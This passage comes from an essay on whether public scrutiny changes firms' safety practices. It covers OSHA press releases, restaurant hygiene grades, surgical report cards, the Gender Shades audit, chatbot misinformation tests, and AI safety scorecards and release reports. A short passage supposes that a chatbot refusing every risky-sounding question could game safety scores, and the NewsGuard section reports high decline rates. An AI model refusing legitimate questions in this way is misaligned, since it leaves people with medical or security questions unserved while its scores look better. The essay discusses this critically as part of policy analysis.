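The news may simply have reminded employers that OSHA might inspect them. In that case, they should mainly have fixed the kinds of violation that OSHA had just punished. Johnson found that near firms just above the threshold, those violations and all others each fell by 0.22 per inspection. But the punished kinds were less common to begin with, so they fell by about 25%, compared with 15% for the rest. Fear of OSHA may therefore explain part of the effect.

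Small local newspapers were more likely to report on a press release, and violations fell about three times as much where the main local paper served relatively few postal areas. This supports the idea that firms take more care where reporters are paying attention, although places with small papers may also differ in other ways.

Johnson estimated that the improvement was about as large in the third year as in the first six months, which suggests that publicity about one large fine can have a lasting effect. Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that he doubted it would. He also pointed out that a firm with a hundred minor violations might never receive a fine big enough for a press release, which is a fair criticism of publicizing only the largest penalties.

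Governments can also withdraw this kind of scrutiny quickly. Humber (2025) noticed in *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price* that OSHA's website had carried no new press releases since January 16, 2025, a few days before Donald Trump returned to office. By summer 2026, OSHA's *News Releases* page was again listing employers and their fines.

### Better hygiene grades, but perhaps not safer food

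In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later Los Angeles County voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, but nobody had required restaurants to show customers the results.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared 13,544 restaurants before and after they received grade cards. Inspections happened at random times, and cities within the county adopted the rule on different dates, so some restaurants had cards before others. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue was unrelated to its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. Economic models of reputation depend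 on customers reacting in this way.

Some cities let restaurants choose whether to display the card. Scores there rose almost as much as where display was compulsory. Jin and Leslie warned that those restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory soon, so the result is only weak support for voluntary disclosure.

According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start of the program to 83% by 2003. Higher scores could reflect cleaner kitchens, inspectors who became more generous once a low grade could hurt a restaurant's business, or both. Jin and Leslie therefore also looked at hospital admissions. They reported that the cards had cut admissions for food-borne illness by 20%, and officials around the world cited this number when they introduced grades of their own.

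The finding that restaurant hygiene grade cards reduced illness has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital records from five years to 26. The longer series showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck Southern California a few years before grading began, and that illness was already falling from that peak when the cards appeared. Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading policies, and found the same apparent effect there.

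Jin and Leslie stood by their conclusion in a reply. They accepted that admissions had not fallen significantly more in Los Angeles than in the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the county's grades might have improved hygiene across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible. Southern California covers 55,000 square miles, and admissions fell just as sharply and as early in distant counties as in Los Angeles. The main source of the outbreak appeared to be a single egg ranch, and the response to it changed the region's food supply.

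Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those still stand. But without the hospital result, nobody can tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. New York City later introduced letter grades, and Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study that found salmonella infections there fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. That is encouraging, but the Los Angeles case shows that an outbreak can easily distort a comparison between regions.

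### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on death rates after heart bypass surgery. A hospital can lower its death rate by operating better or by operating on healthier people. The report cards adjusted for how ill patients were, but doctors know things about their patients that the adjustment misses.

Dranove et al. (2003) studied elderly Americans who had bypass surgery or a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, and compared the two states with the rest of the country. Bypass patients in the two states became 4 to 5% less ill than patients elsewhere, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't select the way they select patients for surgery, did not become less ill. A healthier population therefore doesn't explain the change, because it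 should have affected both groups.

Heart attack patients also became more likely to have bypass surgery within a year. The rate rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and the whole increase was among healthier patients. These patients benefited slightly. Among sicker patients, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks became more common. In one version of the analysis, more of them also died.

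The report cards had one good effect in steering more of the sickest patients to teaching hospitals. But Dranove et al. concluded that patients were worse off overall, at least in the first few years.

*Do Health Care Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients*, a later study of Pennsylvania, reached a different conclusion. It covers a short period when patients could not yet read the report cards but hospitals knew they were coming, and so already had a reason to select patients to improve their results. The death rate among bypass patients fell by only 0.05 percentage points, which the study interprets as a sign that hospitals had neither selected patients nor improved their care. The extent of the gaming is in dispute, but neither study found that surgeons became better at the operation.

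Developers could respond to safety scores in a similar way. A chatbot that refuses every question that sounds risky will rarely say anything dangerous, so it will do well on a test that counts only dangerous answers. People with legitimate questions about medicine or computer security would be worse off, much as the sickest heart patients were. Developers would find it harder to raise their scores this way if the test also counted needless refusals.

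### The face-analysis audit

The closest study of AI companies concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. In May 2017, for a project called Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. They used photographs of members of parliament, of whom 45% were women and 46% had darker skin, whereas most collections of test photographs at the time were dominated by men with lighter skin. All three products made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin.

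On December 19, 2017, before the results were public, the researchers sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed. They were following a practice from computer security in which the person who finds a flaw gives the maker time to fix it. The *New York Times* reported the results on February 9, 2018, and the published paper named all three companies. IBM took 66 days to release a new version of its software, Microsoft 189 and Megvii 190.

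Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that were not in the original audit, Amazon and the small face-recognition company Kairos. The table gives the share of faces that each product misclassified and the gap, in percentage points, between the groups on which it did worst and best.

| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
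|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

Most of the improvement was for women with darker skin, the group that the audit had drawn attention to. The error rate for this group fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies, while the rate for men with lighter skin, already close to zero, hardly changed. In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of women with darker skin, respectively.

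The comparison has a serious weakness, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Face-analysis software was improving quickly, so the two companies might also have made large gains from an even worse starting point. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can draw no conclusions about how fast the two companies improved.

It is still unlikely that Amazon improved as much as the three named companies over the same period, and somewhat unlikely that Kairos did. IBM improved the least of the three, by 17.7 percentage points. To match that, Amazon would have had to start with an error rate of about 49% for women with darker skin, which is about the same as guessing at random. Kairos would have had to start at about 40%, worse than any of the named companies.

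But the difference may have had causes other than the audit. Raji and Buolamwini did not choose the two extra companies at random. They picked Amazon after news that it was promoting its face recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, so neither had escaped attention altogether. If attention to the issue had already pushed them to improve, the comparison would understate the effect of scrutiny. Microsoft and IBM, however, may have started work on their new versions before the researchers contacted them, in which case the comparison could overstate the effect. With only three named companies and two others, chance differences between firms could also explain much of the result.

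The timing and pattern of the improvement are better evidence. All three companies released new versions within about seven months, and all three improved most on the group for which Gender Shades had reported the highest error rates. IBM and Microsoft both cited the study when they announced their updates. The companies did not have the researchers' photographs, so they couldn't simply train their software on the test. But they could have assembled a similar set from the published description, and Raji and Buolamwini note that the products might do less well on other photographs.

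IBM's own results show why outsiders needed to repeat the test. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for women with darker skin after its update, while the follow-up audit found 17%. IBM had counted only predictions with a confidence score of at least 99%. Anyone relying on IBM's figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

The repair was also narrow, since progress on the task that Gender Shades tested did not mean that the industry had dealt with the same weakness elsewhere. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

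IBM tried to fix its data by building a more varied collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, but the people in the photographs had never agreed to take part.

The companies later did more than improve accuracy. In June 2020, after large racial justice protests in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon stopped police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until the country had a federal law on the technology. These decisions gave up revenue, so they count as safety investment, unlike a statement of principles. Gender Shades had given campaigners and members of Congress evidence, but the protests came two years after the audit and put far more pressure on the companies, so the decisions can't be attributed to the audit alone.

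### Repeated tests of chatbots

Gender Shades was a single audit with one follow-up, but some tests of chatbots have been repeated much more often. In 2024, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, began testing ten leading chatbots every month by asking them about false claims circulating online. For the first year it published only the average for the group, so readers could not tell which companies had done badly.

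On average, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 18% of their responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. But they declined 31% of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025, and the share of responses that correctly rejected the claim rose from 51% to 65%. A company could have kept its false-claim rate low by having its chatbot decline questions about the news. Whether the chatbots became safer depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

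NewsGuard named the companies for the first time in August 2025, with false-claim rates ranging from 10% for Anthropic's Claude to 57% for Inflection's chatbot. False claims had not fallen during the preceding year of anonymous results. The economic models would predict this, because a bad average does little harm to any one of ten unnamed companies. But it is a weak test of the models, because many other things changed that year, including how often chatbots searched the web for answers.

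Naming the companies gives each of them a baseline, which Amazon and Kairos lacked. But all ten chatbots were named at the same time, so there would be no unnamed group to show whether any later improvement in their scores would have happened anyway. A better design would be to test twenty chatbots, name ten chosen at random and retest all twenty a few months later. Researchers could run the same experiment across languages, publicising a chatbot's faults in some and not in others. It is also hard to find a comparison group for transparency indexes, which score companies by name year after year.

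### Which AI faults this evidence covers

The companies in Gender Shades faced criticism for a fault that was unusually easy to expose and repair. Anyone who could buy access to the software could measure its error rate, and it was clear whose product had made the mistakes. IBM and Microsoft blamed their training data, which they could change within months. The repair also improved the product for paying customers, since accuracy rose overall as well as for women with darker skin.

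Some faults in frontier models are similar to those exposed by Gender Shades. If a chatbot gives racist answers or explains how to make a weapon in response to a simple request, a reporter can publish the example the same day and repeat the test the following week. The developer can often add a filter or retrain the model without delaying its next release. The evidence from Gender Shades suggests that developers will fix many such faults after someone publicises them. It is less clear that they will fix the underlying weakness and not just the published example.

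Hidden faults are different because someone has to find them first. OSHA's press releases worked, but they reported what inspectors had found using their legal power to enter workplaces. Reporters have no such power over AI developers, but publicity could still have an effect if a regulator or an employee revealed, say, a skipped test. Johnson's results suggest the effect might be strong, since AI researchers are hard to replace and can easily find work elsewhere. But no study with a comparison group has shown such an effect at AI companies.

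Rare harms are hard to study statistically even when they are visible. Food poisoning is common compared with an AI catastrophe, and Los Angeles County has millions of residents. Yet after correcting the flaws in the original study, Ho and colleagues found that they could not reliably detect even a substantial effect of the grades in the hospital data. Their result therefore does not show that the grades did nothing.

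The problem is worse with rarer events. Suppose that AI models cause four serious accidents a year on average, and that new scrutiny cuts the true rate to two. Two accidents in the next year would be weak evidence that the scrutiny worked, because a year with two or fewer would happen about 24% of the time even if nothing had changed. For a disaster that might happen once in several decades, researchers would have to wait far too long for enough cases to compare. They can only study the precautions meant to prevent it, such as testing and security, and developers do most of that work out of sight.

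## Scorecards of company promises and disclosures, 2023 to 2026

People who want to compare developers' safety practices usually grade what the companies publish. A scorecard can give a rough idea of how good each company's practices are. Repeated grading may also show whether companies improve once outsiders grade them, but this is harder to establish because almost every well-known developer is on at least one scorecard, which leaves few ungraded developers for comparison.

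### How researchers build a scorecard

Researchers usually begin by turning a broad subject into indicators, which are narrow yes-or-no questions. In the White House commitments of 2023, for example, companies promised to empower trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues looked for companies that publicly identified such a team and whose documents showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only two of the 16 companies, Google and Inflection, qualified.

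Researchers next gather evidence by searching public documents or asking the companies for it. Two people then score every company separately and discuss any disagreements. Wang and colleagues report that their scorers initially agreed on 76% of 480 decisions, and they attribute many of the disagreements to vague wording in the promises. Some researchers also send companies their draft scores, so the companies can object or disclose more before the results come out.

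Scores depend heavily on the standard used. Anthropic satisfied 80% of the White House indicators but scored 34% in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). That paper, by researchers at SaferAI, compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's score was the highest, the median was 18%, and Cohere's was the lowest at 8%.

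A score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that a company does a third of what it should. But a company could have scored 54% on Stelling and colleagues' standard just by copying the best practice among the twelve frameworks on every criterion. The scores also cover only what companies wrote in their frameworks. Seven of the twelve got zero for internal audit, but some of those may audit their safety work without mentioning it.

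### Broken promises or silence?

Wang and colleagues graded every company that had signed the White House commitments, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was about 53%, and it differs slightly between versions of the paper.

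A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke a promise. A zero on an indicator means that the researchers found no adequate public document, and for most of their promises, the companies never agreed to publish proof. A missing document is stronger evidence of a broken promise when the company had agreed to publish it.

A company that promised to report something publicly breaks that promise if it publishes nothing about it. By Wang and colleagues' standard, even OpenAI fell short here, because they found no adequate account of its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses.

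If a measure works only when people know about it, a company's silence also suggests that it hasn't taken the measure. The companies promised to reward outsiders who find flaws in their AI systems, which works only if outsiders know about the reward. Eight companies scored zero on this promise and the average was 34%, so many of them probably had no such scheme. Salesforce cited its reward programme but didn't specify that it covered its AI systems.

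A company's silence is much less informative when the promise is to secure model weights. Companies averaged 17% on this promise, and eleven scored zero. They may keep quiet for security reasons, and some signatories develop few models of their own, so they have little to protect.

Later evidence suggests that some companies scored zero for security because they had not disclosed their practices. When a team that included two of Wang's co-authors asked a similar question in 2025, eight of 13 developers gave an adequate answer, and some of them published the information because of the request. IBM, one of the eleven companies to which Wang and colleagues had given a zero, was among the eight, although it may have tightened its security in the meantime. Meta, another of the eleven, still gave no adequate answer, but it lets anyone download the weights of its flagship model anyway.

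High scores can mislead too. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but companies that don't make such models passed automatically. Among the eight that do, the average was 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for constructive steps even if their other conduct conflicted with the promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

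Wang and colleagues graded the companies only once, so their scores can't show whether the commitments led any of them to change their practices. They recommend that companies publish a report, six months after making a commitment, on what they did to keep it.

### Three rounds of transparency scores

Researchers have repeated one scorecard twice. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a group from Stanford and other universities scored ten developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Only about a dozen of the 100 indicators concerned risks and safeguards. The rest covered subjects such as training data, workers' wages, energy use and terms of service. A company's total therefore measures its disclosure in general, of which disclosure about safety is only a small part.

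The average rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in the most recent edition, in December 2025. The table shows the nine companies scored in both of the last two editions.

| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
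| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 |

In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same indicators but asked companies to report on each one. Fourteen of the 19 companies contacted agreed. On average, they disclosed previously non-public information on 16.6 indicators, which raised their scores by 14.2 points.

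About two-thirds of the 21-point rise came from information that companies released as part of the scoring process. Without it, the average would have been about 44. Some of the remaining seven points may come from the new method, since a company is less likely than an outside researcher to overlook its own documents.

Some of the new information was useful. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its first model card for the model under review, and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, revealed how much computing power and energy it had used. But little of the new information required safety work. Some of the biggest gains in disclosure concerned the treatment of people who label training data, largely because several companies explained that they didn't use outside workers.

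Bommasani and colleagues also compared the eight companies they had scored in 2023 with six newcomers, much as the follow-up to Gender Shades did. The eight led by only one point, though they should have been well ahead if public grading had put pressure on them. This is only weak evidence against a strong effect, because the newcomers could also read the 2023 results and wrote their own reports.

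The fall in 2025 is even harder to interpret because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, revised 36 and kept nine unchanged. Many of the revised indicators were stricter. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

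The list of companies changed as well. Two of the three highest scorers from 2024 were no longer on it, and the four companies scored for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22. Among the nine companies in the table, the average fell by about 6 points, from 55 to 49, compared with 17 points for the headline figures. The stricter indicators may explain some of the 6-point drop.

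Scores still fell for seven of the nine companies, three of them sharply. Mistral, a French developer, lost 37 points, Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14. Some of the decline came from companies actually disclosing less. OpenAI had told the researchers which supplier provided the computing power for GPT-4, but it didn't do so for its newer model o3. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

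Mistral's fall has other possible causes. The researchers assessed each company's flagship model, and anyone could download the Mistral model they assessed in 2024, but not the one they assessed in 2025. Mistral also didn't write its own report in 2025, so the researchers relied on what they could find. Anthropic didn't write one either, which could account for its smaller drop of 5 points.

### Large companies in the middle, business suppliers at the top

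Wan and colleagues noticed that five of the most influential developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all placed near the middle of the 2025 ranking. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a low position but gain little from a high one. If so, public grading would discourage large developers from falling behind their peers but give them little reason to do better.

The earlier scores fit this explanation fairly well. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five was 42 points in 2023. It shrank to 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025, as Amazon climbed from the bottom and Meta and OpenAI dropped from near the top. But xAI, also a prominent developer, tied for last place with 14 points. Microsoft had written a report in 2024 but declined to take part in 2025, and the researchers didn't score it. Declining may be another way to avoid a low ranking, though the researchers scored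 six other companies that hadn't provided reports.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic and OpenAI are in the middle because they reveal a lot about safeguards and almost nothing about what goes into their models. Each got 80% for disclosing the safeguards built into its models but zero for disclosing the computing power it used. Disclosing safeguards carries little risk for a developer and may improve its reputation. Details of computing power could help rivals, and details of training data could help people suing over copyright. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were also among the six highest scorers on Wang and colleagues' scorecard, which puts more emphasis on safety.

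The researchers also found that companies selling mainly to businesses disclosed far more in 2025 than other developers did. AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer averaged 68. The seven developers that served both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that focused on consumers averaged 23. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to business customers wanting to know more before they buy, because they take on some of a model's risks when they build a product with it. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part in the 2024 round because customers had asked about transparency.

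All four business suppliers wrote their own reports, which tends to raise a company's score, but this doesn't explain the whole difference, because the three other companies that wrote reports (Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged only 36. Earlier scores cast more doubt on customer demand as the explanation. AI21 Labs and Amazon scored 25 and 12 in 2023, and the four business suppliers averaged 59 in 2024, almost the same as everyone else, although business customers had reasons to ask questions in those years too. Perhaps those customers have become more demanding, but with only four companies, the result could also reflect the priorities of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. One company turned down the researchers' invitation, saying this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a business supplier.

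Wan and colleagues attribute most of the variation to how much each company cares about transparency. IBM and Meta were 4 points apart in 2024 and 64 points apart in 2025, although the same researchers graded both. If public grading strongly influenced all developers, two large American companies should not have moved so far in opposite directions.

### Letter grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, instead asks a panel of experts to give each developer letter grades. It published its first edition in November 2024, covering six companies, and further editions in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The newest, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine.

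The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. They use company documents, research papers, test results, news articles and a survey of the companies. Seven outside reviewers then grade each company in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades and does not reveal who gave which grade.

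| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

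Small changes in these grades mean little. A C+ requires a score of 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If one of the seven reviewers had graded OpenAI a full letter higher, its average would have risen by 0.14, enough to restore the C+.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but its score of 1.32 is barely a D+. If the Future of Life Institute used the same grade boundaries in December, Meta's score rose by no more than about 0.3. The institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework, which is a form of disclosure, and with rewards for people who report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. The rewards count as a modest safety investment because they cost Meta money.

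xAI's fall from fourth to seventh is more substantial. Its score must have dropped by at least 0.35, again assuming the same boundaries. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company. It also criticised xAI for leaving important dangers out of its tests and having no procedure linking bad test results to release decisions. The score of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fell even further, by at least 0.53. But neither company answered the survey, so the reviewers had less information about them than about the leaders.

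Bad news can also lower a grade. Announcing the December 2025 results for the institute in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) attributed a drop in grades for current harms largely to recent incidents involving ChatGPT. An incident may well be a sign of poor safety work, but it can come to light long after the decisions that caused it, so the grade may fall in a year when the company is spending more on safety.

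The institute is not neutral. It wants the index to create reputational pressure, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. Another of its projects is a public statement against developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises developers who let customers download their models and add their own safety controls.

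These views probably affect the harshness of the grades more than the order of the companies. No company got higher than a D+ for its plans to prevent an AI catastrophe, and a panel less worried about such catastrophes might have been more generous. But Wang and colleagues, who used yes-or-no indicators instead of such a panel, also ranked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of Meta.

### What grading has changed

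The clearest effect of grading is that companies publish more when researchers ask. After Wan and colleagues sent out draft scores in 2025, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators each, which raised the average score by almost 10 points within a couple of months. That is too little time to build a safety team or complete a new set of tests for dozens of indicators, so most of the gain must have come from better descriptions of existing work.

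Companies have been much slower to publish results that require expensive work. In 2024, 12 of the 14 developers described the risks of their models, and eight gave examples. Only five published adequate tests for unintended harms such as bias, and only four for deliberate misuse. In 2025, 12 of 13 published tests of their models' abilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models for risks before release and published the results when the models came out. Only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

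This pattern doesn't prove that the other companies skipped the tests. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they had the information on certain indicators but didn't want to release it because of lawsuits or trade secrets. Others said they didn't have it and producing it would be costly. Companies in the first group could raise their scores just by publishing, while those in the second would have to do new work. The published scores don't distinguish between the two, so they are a poor guide to how much safety work grading has caused.

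Public grading has also failed to get companies to publish some documents that take little effort to produce. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had still not published a safety framework. The company, then called Zhipu, had promised in Seoul to publish one by early 2025, and the institute's panel had given the company a D in December 2025.

Companies have cooperated less with one scorecard over time and more with another. In 2024, 74% of the companies the transparency researchers contacted agreed to write a report, but only 30% did in 2025. One company said its team was too busy. The Future of Life Institute's survey attracted little interest at first, but five of eight companies answered it in the December 2025 edition and five of nine in the next. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions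 inside companies. He may be right, but he has an interest in saying so, and he gave no example of a decision it had changed.

Interviews with the people who make safety decisions at AI developers would be better evidence. Bommasani and colleagues describe Kogen's study of an older index that ranked technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen read the index team's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 campaign groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced the companies. A similar study of AI developers could ask whether a poor grade had ever led a company to hire safety staff, pay for more tests or delay a release.

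In December 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index that grades the models themselves, so it doesn't depend on what developers disclose. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public tests with a new one, which checks whether a model still refuses harmful requests when people use common tricks to get around its safeguards. The index also measures whether models answer harmless questions, so refusing everything doesn't help. Training a model to do well on the four public tests might still raise a company's score.

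## Safety reports at release, before and after they became a legal duty

Individual releases are easier to check than a scorecard that combines many promises into one number, because each model has a known release date and its safety report either comes with it or doesn't. No American law required these reports in 2025. California has required them from developers of the most powerful models since January 1, 2026, so we can compare what the same companies did before and after. The comparison is rough because the models also became far more capable in that time and attracted more attention.

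### Late and missing reports in 2025

The table shows four releases from 2025 that drew complaints and, for contrast, two whose reports came out on the same day as the model. These releases are not a random sample, so they don't show how often reports were late.

| Model | Released | Safety report | Outside testing named | Public pressure | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | February 2 | February 25 | Outside testers, but no organisations | Criticism of the delay | Published the report after three weeks |
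| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16 | None at first; unnamed testers from April 28 | Press questions, then a letter from 60 UK lawmakers | Said it had tested the model before release |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None | None | Criticism from researchers | Said it was not a frontier model |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 | No organisation | Criticism from researchers at rival developers | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |
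| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 7 | August 7 | Several organisations | None over timing | Not needed |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29 | September 29 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | None over timing | Not needed |

All six models came from famous companies and got heavy press coverage, so a lack of attention can't explain the late reports. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 came from the same company, less than four months apart. Nolan reports that OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 was that its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model, so it could hardly give the same reason, and instead it called the release "experimental". Under a voluntary promise, each company could decide which releases the promise covered.

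Reports published on time can also lack detail. Meta's model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, was about as brief as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, who called the industry's lapses "particularly disappointing" because the same companies had promised these reports in 2023 and again in 2024.

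A late report does some harm even if the company tested properly, because people use the model for weeks without knowing what the tests found. It also makes it harder for outsiders to verify that the tests were done before release, since a company that publishes six weeks later could have run some of them in the meantime.

### The questions about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public for free on March 25, 2025, and published nothing about safety tests. On April 2, according to Nolan and Kahn, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was experimental. The release date and the TechCrunch statement come from *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*,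 a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI.

Fortune also asked Google whether the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart had tested the model. Google didn't answer, though it had given the UK institute earlier Gemini models. It still hadn't released a safety report when Nolan and Kahn published their article on April 9.

On April 16 Google replaced the experimental version with a "preview" version, which PauseAI describes as essentially the same model, and published a six-page model card that did not mention outside testing. On April 28 Google added a reference to "third party external testers." A longer report followed in late June, but none of the reports from those months named the testers or indicated whether a government was among them.

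In their August letter, the 60 lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and give the exact dates of their tests. Google replied that the UK institute had tested Gemini 2.5, which it had declined to tell Fortune in April, but it still didn't say when the institute got access. The date matters because testers who see a model before release can persuade the company to delay or change it. If the institute got access after March 25, its tests could only help to fix a model that people were already using.

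Public pressure may have sped up some of this disclosure. The card appeared a week after Fortune's article, although Google had already promised one. The confirmation about the UK institute came in direct response to the letter. But nothing here shows that Google ran an extra test or withheld a feature because of the criticism. The episode provides decent evidence that pressure can slowly extract information, though almost none about safety investment.

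PauseAI accuses Google of breaking two of the promises it made in Seoul. The accusation about testing is weak, because companies promised only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". PauseAI has a stronger case on disclosure, because Google promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in its risk assessments, but for five months it would not say whether any had. Google says it kept all its commitments.

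### Months of testing become days

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its models from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the company's testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some o3 testers had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

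OpenAI did not deny that testing had become faster. It said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it was confident in its tests for catastrophic risks.

Both could be partly right. To cover in one week what once took six months, testers would have to work about 26 times as fast. Software can do that for a fixed list of questions, and a company might spend more on chips for a week of automated tests than it once spent on months of manual ones. Automation helps less when people have to explore an unfamiliar model and think of new ways it could fail. A tester doing that might find something in the second month that nobody had noticed in the first.

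Other developers also gave outside testers little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators generally get days rather than weeks. The UK institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The release table doesn't show this, because it measures whether a developer published its report on time and named its testers, and Anthropic did both for that model.

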